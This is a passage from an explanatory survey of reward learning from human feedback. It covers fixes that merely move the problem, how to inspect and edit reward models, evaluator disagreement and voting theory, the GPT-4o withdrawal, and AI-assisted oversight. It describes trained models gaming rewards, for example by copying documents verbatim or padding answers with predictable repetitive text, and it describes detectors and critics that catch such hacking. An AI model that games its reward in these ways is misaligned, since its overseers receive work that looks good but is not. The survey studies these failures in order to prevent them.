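### Fixes that move the problem

Even if evaluators overcome these problems and the reward model learns to penalise exactly the behaviour they objected to, whatever made that behaviour earn a high reward may remain. Training then moves the policy to the highest-reward behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover, which is often similar to the old one. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, a boat that loses points for circling might instead go back and forth across the same three targets.

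The example with three outputs can show how stubborn this is. Suppose that C comes in three versions, all with the same flaw, and that the reward model wrongly scores them at 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The good output, A, scores 1.39. The starting model produces each version of C 1% of the time, A 30% of the time, and B, which scores 0, otherwise. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), the best policy produces:

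| Versions that evaluators have corrected | C1 | C2 | C3 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 23% | 9% | 4% |
| C1 | 0% | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| C1 and C2 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first correction eliminates nearly two thirds of what the policy was producing, yet the flawed share falls only from 96% to 88%.

The argument holds only if other versions of the behaviour earn almost as much reward and the correction fails to generalise to them. If the reward model learns what the three versions have in common, one correction is enough. If it doesn't, online feedback can still succeed by removing the versions one at a time, as long as there are few of them and evaluators recognise each one when it appears. But evaluators correct the obvious versions first, so the remaining versions are the ones they tend to miss.

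In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (November 2026), Nagori trained language models to answer questions from documents that the system supplies. The rewards were word-based measures that took little compute and stood in for the qualities that AI judges score, such as faithfulness to the documents. Nagori then tested two interventions in a crossed design with six matched sets of runs. One was a format penalty, a common measure against gaming, which in this case stopped growing beyond a certain point. The other was what Nagori calls "cleaning". Models copied text word for word from the documents at a rate of 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone.

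Copying lowered accuracy. On medical research questions, counting only answers that a model stated itself, the trained models averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the original model. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). An AI judge that checked answers only against the documents would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful. But when models gamed the reward by repeating the question inside a labelled section, their accuracy didn't suffer. These rewards came from formulas rather than human judgements, so Nagori's result shows that a penalty can backfire, but not how often this happens when people supply the feedback.

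Adding a reward for something good can fail in a similar way. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) starts from a reward that checks whether a response obeys precise instructions, but not whether it is a natural answer to the request. An obvious fix is to add a bonus for responses to which the original model assigns high probability, given the request alone. With this bonus, the policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

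A penalty can work well when it covers the whole flaw. *Steering RL Training* tested penalising or excluding samples that a detector flagged as reward hacking during training. With a perfectly accurate detector, both methods curbed the hacking, and the models did at least as well as one trained where no hacking was possible. Less accurate detectors still reduced hacking but made the models somewhat worse at coding. However, a perfect detector requires already knowing exactly which behaviour counts as cheating.

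### Inspecting the reward model

Developers can examine the reward model directly instead of inferring what it rewards from behaviour. The model may be easier to understand than the behaviour, since a simple goal can require complicated actions. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested this idea on small grid maps and Atari games in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They mapped which pixels affected the reward most, then fed the reward model artificial scenes to check their guesses about how it worked.

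In one grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a green goal square, which could be in either of two corners. The learned reward was almost perfect on ordinary data, but it was 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. This rule works on ordinary data because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The reward model's output was close to 1 when the researchers deleted the goal from the image, and negative when they added many goals. In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model had learned to rely on the score display.

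The researchers trained these models on the true reward, without any human error, so the wrong rules came from the data alone and more careful evaluators would not have prevented them.

Inspection was less useful for predicting what a policy would do. When the researchers put a goal in both corners, the learned scores changed completely, to about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Being on a goal still scored higher, so policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues note that the same rule would fail catastrophically in a world with an object that makes all the goals disappear. A developer who finds a wrong rule still has to work out whether any policy would exploit it.

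*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why counting a reward's errors isn't enough to tell people how to fix it. In its analysis, a wrong answer spreads during training if an automatic checker accepts it on many different problems. If the checker accepts it on only a few, the rejections on the other problems make it less common. Accepting many *different* wrong answers raises the checker's error rate but doesn't strengthen this effect. The same wrong answer can also spread early in training and decline later. The analysis uses simplifying assumptions that real models violate.

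Language models can now do some of the searching for flaws. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of what a reward model wrongly favours. The method found both known and new biases. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often preferred answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content. A person comparing two answers would probably never suspect that the spacing affected the model's preference.

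### Editing the reward and testing the edit

Once developers know what is wrong, they can try to change the reward model directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) presents a correction to a reward model's internal workings, and reports that it also holds up on unfamiliar data and can be extended to newly discovered biases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties from outside the reward model. A language model looks for bad habits in high-scoring replies, and each new habit becomes a penalty that an AI judge checks every later reply against. The judge sees only one reply and its conversation, so each penalty has to describe something visible there. This excludes flaws such as giving everyone the same stock advice, because each reply may look acceptable on its own.

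Programmers who fix a bug usually run regression tests, which check that the fix hasn't broken anything that used to work. Reward functions can be tested too. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that reads scanned documents. Its developers tested every part of their reward on made-up answers before training and found that an empty answer could collect a quarter of the total score, because parts of the reward with nothing to compare returned a middling value instead of zero. They also added a penalty for unnecessary formatting, because their formatting tests checked only whether the right formatting was present, and a model could have scored higher by styling every line.

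Such tests can reveal only what developers thought to check, and developers who forgot the vase when they wrote the reward will probably forget it again when they write the tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared deliberately weakened checkers with an exact one before training. Dropping one important rule changed about 10% of a checker's decisions, and no audit that lacked the same rule could have detected the difference.

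*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a complete maintenance cycle for rewards. The system would learn a reward from examples of expert behaviour, separately from any policy, so that developers could inspect, edit and reuse it. Automated attackers would then search this reward for wrong scores. Human experts would review groups of similar flaws, and the system would extend each verdict to the rest of the group. A correction could be a local patch, a change to how raw scores become rewards, or a direct edit to the model's parameters. Attackers would probe the area around the patch, and regression tests would check the corrected reward against a library of behaviour known to be good, before a person gave final approval.

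This would address several of the problems above, especially fixes that create new loopholes nearby. But Malomgré and Simoens present only a blueprint and a toy illustration, without experiments. They acknowledge that methods that allow precise local edits, such as comparing each case with its nearest stored examples, generalise poorly to complex data, while large neural networks generalise well but editing them may erase other things they have learned.

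Separating the reward from the policy also has a drawback. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, new policies found loopholes in finished reward models that had worked well during the original training. An attacker that searches the reward model directly might find such loopholes earlier, but only if it searches at least as well as the policy does. Malomgré and Simoens plan to monitor policies in test environments and in use, and to direct the attackers towards the gaps this reveals. Their blueprint leaves the reviewers to determine whether the experts could then recognise the flaws in time.

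## What does the system learn when people disagree about the fix?

Suppose a chatbot's answers are too long for half of its evaluators and too short for the other half. Both groups notice what bothers them and report it accurately, but they want opposite corrections. A standard reward model still gives each answer only one score. That score depends on why people disagree, which outputs they compare and how the developers combine the evaluators' judgements.

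### How often evaluators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two large sets of comparisons between chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if evaluators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Evaluators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one evaluator who thought it significantly better than the other.

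Experts also disagree with each other. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still favoured opposite answers 9.2% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people disagree less as the difference in quality between two answers grows. But Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed with each other about as often when one answer came from a much better model as when the two models were closely matched. However, a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any single answer.

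*SocialArena* (2026), a more recent test of language models' social intelligence, had three people choose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of the items, and all three differed on 8%. Two randomly chosen people therefore gave the same label about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. The rates from these datasets are not directly comparable because the datasets use different numbers of labels and different definitions of disagreement.

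### Error, taste or a different reading

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also went through samples of the disputed pairs by hand to find out what people disagreed about. A pair could have more than one cause. These were the most common:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
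| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Most of these are differences that more careful evaluators would still have. Mistakes are a mixed case, since one evaluator may miss a mistake that another sees and considers minor. But the list has no category for careless evaluation, so the researchers could have recorded a misclick as a preference for long answers. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice to find unstable judgements.

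Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used two existing datasets to compare the ratings that the same person gave to identical or very similar items. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

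Developers could discard the judgements of inconsistent people, but this would change the outcome. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of people rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. This link could be partly an artefact, because someone who gives nearly every request a very high score will also look consistent.

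People may also choose different answers even though they find both acceptable. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. That figure is little evidence of shared views, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptances at that rate would have produced about 80%. It does show that picking a single winner leaves out answers that most people accepted.

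These causes call for different treatment. Extra judgements average out slips and moods, but not differences in taste.

### How one score settles a dispute

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made each judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

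*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) derives why the learned scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against its opponents. The training loss is lowest when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual averages.

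Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If evaluators compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the Borda counts are

A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

Now B comes first. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. They predict the average win rates perfectly but get every individual comparison wrong:

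| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

Most people prefer A to B, but the reward model predicts the opposite. Training then exaggerates this predicted preference. If the starting model produces the three outputs equally often and the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.1), the best policy produces B 95% of the time.

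B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics accuse it of rewarding bland ones. Voters in an election would know which rule applied, but in reward learning the rule follows from the choice of loss function, and developers may never have considered that choice as a way of settling disputes.

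Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. Before training, many replace the individual judgements of each pair with the majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks options by how many of these majority votes they win. In the example, A wins both of its votes and comes first again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual judgement.

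### Who chooses the comparisons

C cannot win, but its share of the outputs determines whether A or B does. If developers pick outputs at random for comparison, and A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs.

This could easily happen with a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in many wordings. If several outputs are versions of C, each one adds another comparison that B always wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, so that ten paraphrases count for about as much as one answer. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

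With online feedback, once training has made C rare, most new comparisons are between A and B, and A wins those. If the developers train only on the newest comparisons, the policy may switch from B to A even though nobody has changed their mind.

Evaluators also can't express a preference for an answer they are never shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, people's choices between them will never reveal this difference.

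To find out how common this is, they had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers that reflected different values, and put the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values. An AI model judged which values each answer reflected, with 80 to 91% accuracy on answers the researchers had labelled themselves.

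### A mild majority and a strongly affected minority

Comparisons record which output people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students in the United States apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on users' feedback will mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford to study.

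Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 points. On average, mentioning them is worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points

But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants, so the reward model scores it ln 4 = 1.39 below leaving them out. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, mentioning the grants would lower the average by 0.6 points, but every comparison would still come out the same way, so the reward model would learn the same scores.

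Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's individual deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. This assumption is reasonable for slips of attention, but it fails when one option matters a great deal to one group.

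More informative questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out what kinds of people there are and how common each is. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

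People who know how developers will use their answers also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three outputs, the 60% who want A can get it by claiming to prefer C to B. B's Borda count then falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Paid evaluators who will never use the system have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot they rely on have more.

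### What social choice theory rules out

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is Arrow's theorem, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it places four demands on them:

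- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

The only rule that meets all four demands is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Borda count fails the last demand, which is why adding C could reverse the order of A and B. The theorem means that developers have to give something up, not that fair aggregation is impossible. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that in practice they have to give up the last demand.

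Many voting rules remain, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters, of whom 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Borda count puts C first, while another established rule puts A first and a third puts B first. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

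Researchers have proposed Nash learning from human feedback for such cases. It uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. With these 23 voters, that policy would produce a random mixture of the three outputs. In the earlier example, however, a majority prefers A to each of the others, so the policy would always produce A, and 40% of people would always get their last choice.

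Reward models can even fail the demand about unanimity, scoring B above A when everyone prefers A. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for reward models that score each output with a weighted sum of fixed features and are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or many similar ones. The reward model has to use the same weights for every comparison, and the weights that best fit all the others may get this one wrong. This can happen even if, for each person, some weighted sum of the same features would reproduce their ranking exactly.

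Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that always respects unanimity. The rule also reproduces every majority preference whenever some weighted sum can do so. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry method.

These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. Much of the theory also leaves out similarity between outputs, which reward models depend on to generalise. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which accounts for similarity, observes that most work connecting the two fields treats the options as unrelated candidates.

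### Four ways to handle disagreement

A reward model can record how much opinions differ as well as their average. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict a range of scores for each output. They tested it on comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, some of which reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of their predicted range, this fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%.

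Judging answers by the bottom of the range suits disputes about serious harm, because one strong objection is enough to lower an answer's score. But people who object to ordinary medical advice can lower its score just as easily. The range also doesn't show how much people care. It could show that users disagree about Pell Grants, but not that one side has far more to lose.

Separate reward models for different groups can avoid the dispute. In the three-output example, 60% of people would get A and 40% would get B, so everyone would get their first choice. Developers usually sort evaluators by demographics or by similar preferences and train one model for each group. Some go further and adapt a shared model to each user, using a few of that person's judgements.

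Each group then has less data. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. A user who enjoys flattery would get more of it. Conitzer and colleagues add that separating people can create unnecessary divisions, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Separation also fails when people share the consequences. If two people in the same room disagree about whether the robot should risk the vase, giving each a reward model does not settle what the robot should do.

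Developers can instead ask the public about written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*), then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that survey participants largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted some changes where they did not.

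Consultation shows where people disagree before their views are combined into a score, and people who object can point to the sentence they object to. But a group that makes up 2% of the population would supply only about 20 of 1,000 respondents, and people who agree on a rule may still disagree about how it applies. The company also chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as one of several influences on a document that OpenAI itself revises.

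The developer can also decide without waiting for a majority, and so can protect the low-income students and take into account effects that users don't notice. But people who disagree can then do little except complain or leave. Some of these decisions also go unnoticed, such as whom to hire as evaluators. Jha found that six models ranked the same whether experts or crowdworkers judged them, although the two groups often disagreed about individual answers. Someone who checked only the ranking would have concluded that the choice of evaluators made no difference. Using AI graders doesn't avoid this choice either, since all three that Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

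### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering. People who worried about flattery saw this as a further correction after the withdrawal of the April update. Many users felt it as a loss and protested, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and supporters were still campaigning to save it eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Supporters used an online Q&A with OpenAI's Sam Altman to complain that the newer models had become less intelligent. Other companies' software can still use some versions of GPT-4o, but this will end on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for website owners from the web agency Digital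 Matters.

The protesters may have wanted the flattery back, or they may have missed something else about GPT-4o. One long-standing supporter quoted by 量子位 praised it for keeping up with jokes, tone and what was happening on camera. Someone who preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a comparison could have had either reason, and a reward model would have learned the same thing from both. Losing a familiar model may matter as well. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, its fans also called the replacement inferior, as Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

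The dispute resembles the Pell Grant example in that a group of unknown size cares far more than most other users do. But the minority there is clearly right about its own interests. Some of GPT-4o's supporters may be attached to behaviour that harms them, while others have lost something that was good for them. Counting the protesters, or measuring how strongly they feel, would not show which supporters are in which group.

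In October 2026 the same supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. Everyone could then use the model they preferred. But OpenAI could no longer withdraw GPT-4o or correct every copy, even if users later agreed that it had a serious flaw.

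## Can AI assistance catch what people miss?

An evaluator who would miss a false date in a long answer can often confirm the mistake in seconds once someone points it out. Many researchers therefore want AI systems to point out such mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of rewarding intended behaviour correctly even when people cannot judge it efficiently. An AI assistant leaves the verdict to the evaluator and tries to make it more accurate, whereas an AI grader, which already supplies much of the reward in ordinary training, replaces the evaluator's verdict.

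### Training one system to help judge the next

Leike and colleagues call their proposal recursive reward modelling. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. An evaluator would have to read two whole books to make a single comparison, which makes ordinary reward learning very expensive. The recursive version would work like this:

1. People divide the evaluation into parts, such as plot, grammar, the development of the characters and the flow of the prose.
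2. Developers train assistants to report on each part, for example by summarising the plot. People can judge these reports unaided, so ordinary reward learning is enough.
3. The novel-writing system produces books, and the assistants report on each one.
4. Evaluators judge the books with the help of the reports, and their judgements train the reward model for the novel-writing system.

Developers can then use systems trained in this way to help people judge the next, more general system. At every level, the assistant's task has to be easier than the task it helps to evaluate. For example, summarising a plot is easier than writing a novel, because it takes far less text and most educated people could do it.

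The list of parts also has to be complete. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novels, training may push it in any direction, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system reduced the attributes missing from its proxy. For instance, without an assistant that looks for copied passages, the system could learn to take its best chapters from other books. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list and another point out what the list omits.

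### The argument from complexity theory

Leike and colleagues' example of the round trip, which is slow to find but quick to check, describes a person working alone. In logical notation, the policy looks for an output *x* that passes the person's check φ:

∃x φ(x)

An assistant makes a harder kind of task possible:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This means that some output *x* passes the check for every *y*. For example, *x* might be a program that has to work on 10,000 possible inputs, and *y* one of those inputs. A person working alone would have to run the program 10,000 times. An assistant can instead name the input on which the program is most likely to fail, and the person runs the program on that input alone. If the assistant always finds a failing input when there is one, a single successful run shows that the program is correct.

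Each additional system can add another alternation of "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues point out that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of these alternations. They take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy holds only if the final check is quick and free of errors and the assistant finds the decisive objection. Suppose half of all programs are faulty and the assistant finds a failing input for only 60% of the faulty ones. Then 29% of the programs that pass are faulty. The final check is a bigger problem for a novel, because there is no quick and exact test of a good plot. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are much easier to check than to solve, although nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, writing novels or running companies may not be among those problems.

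Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one system to the next. Suppose that each system's error rate is 2% plus a fixed multiple of its assistant's error rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the error rates of the first four systems are 2%, 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%, and no later system exceeds 4%. If the multiple is 1.5, the first four rates are 2%, 5%, 9.5% and 16.3%. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors from growing by using several assistants, or by training some of them to look for the others' mistakes. If that works, people could trust the whole chain by an argument like mathematical induction, in which each system is sound because the one before it was.

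### Early experiments with critiques

The simplest kind of assistant writes a critique, a short description of what is wrong with an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Evaluators listed every flaw they could find in a summary of part of a longer text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were major or critical.

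More objections could mean that people accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and then judge whether other evaluators' objections were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |

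The share of invalid objections hardly changed, but their number rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary because evaluators made more objections overall.

Even a large rise in the detection rate, from 27% to 45%, might not be enough to correct a reward model. In the earlier example with three outputs, the flawed output C scores above B unless evaluators catch its flaw at least half the time. C's score is 0.77 at a detection rate of 27% and 0.16 at 45%, which is still above B's score of 0. The experiment didn't test comparisons directly. Saunders and colleagues had first tried having evaluators compare outputs, but found that task harder to work with.

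They also found that the model could often detect that an answer was flawed without producing a critique that explained the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An evaluator who relies on critiques would miss such flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic for computer code, based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. The critic, CriticGPT, found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

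The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. In the other three quarters or so of these cases, the reported problem was either too minor to matter much or not there at all.

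The critic model tested by McAleese and colleagues invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. Critics that invented more bugs also found more real ones. People who edited the model's critique found about as many problems as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without help. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved judgements, and they warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into evaluators' labels.

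Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described a further experiment from the same project, in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it. Those with a critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the result a resounding "maybe". False alarms could explain a weak effect. Suppose half of 100 programs are faulty, and a person working alone catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. That person gets 75 verdicts right. If, with a critic, the person catches 80% of the faulty programs but wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones, the total is still 75.

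### Debate and answers that are easy to check

A critic gives only one side, whereas in debate two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped people answer reading questions and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Those experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a single model argued for its answer, and training the model made people accept more wrong answers. An opponent could have pointed out the evidence the model invented, but this helps only if the judge can tell which debater is right about the evidence, for example because both have to quote the text.

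Leike described a related method that trains a model to write solutions people can check. It uses three models and school mathematics problems with known answers. An honest model tries to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier. A "sneaky" model tries to convince the same verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Unlike debaters, the honest and sneaky models never reply to each other, and they keep the same roles throughout.

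People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As this training went on, they became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. However, training the honest model to write easily checked solutions left it solving fewer problems than the researchers thought it could. Leike suggests letting the model work out a problem privately before it writes a solution for the reader, but the team had not tried this.

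The method requires developers to train a model on tasks with known answers, and they would have to hope that it keeps writing clearly on tasks without them.

### Using a reward model to find its own errors

Assistants can also look for flaws in the reward itself. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to generate answers that the same model scores wrongly.

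The search starts from comparisons in the training data. To find good answers with scores that are too low, the method generates a new answer one token at a time, using a language model trained on people's preferences. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. The language model should keep the answer good even as its score falls. If the new answer scores below the answer that people rejected, the method has found an error. To find bad answers with scores that are too high, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

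Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of comparisons that the reward model already predicted most confidently. They added the errors to the training data with the correct ranking and trained a new reward model. They then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, and misspelling or capitalising harmful words. On average, these changes affected the new reward model less than the old one, though it did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered answers, its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test comparisons, so these drops amount to about three and nine comparisons and could easily be chance.

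REFORM needs no new human judgements, which saves labelling work but limits what it can find. It assumes that an answer is good if it comes from the model trained on people's preferences. If evaluators consistently preferred confident answers with factual mistakes, that model would write such answers, and REFORM would treat them as good. The method can make a reward model apply the evaluators' preferences more consistently, but it can't detect where those preferences were mistaken. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the answers it finds. They also acknowledge that the method gives examples of errors without explaining them, and can't find every error.

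### When researchers can measure the flaw

AI systems can now do much of the work of correcting a flaw once someone has found a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and false claims, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

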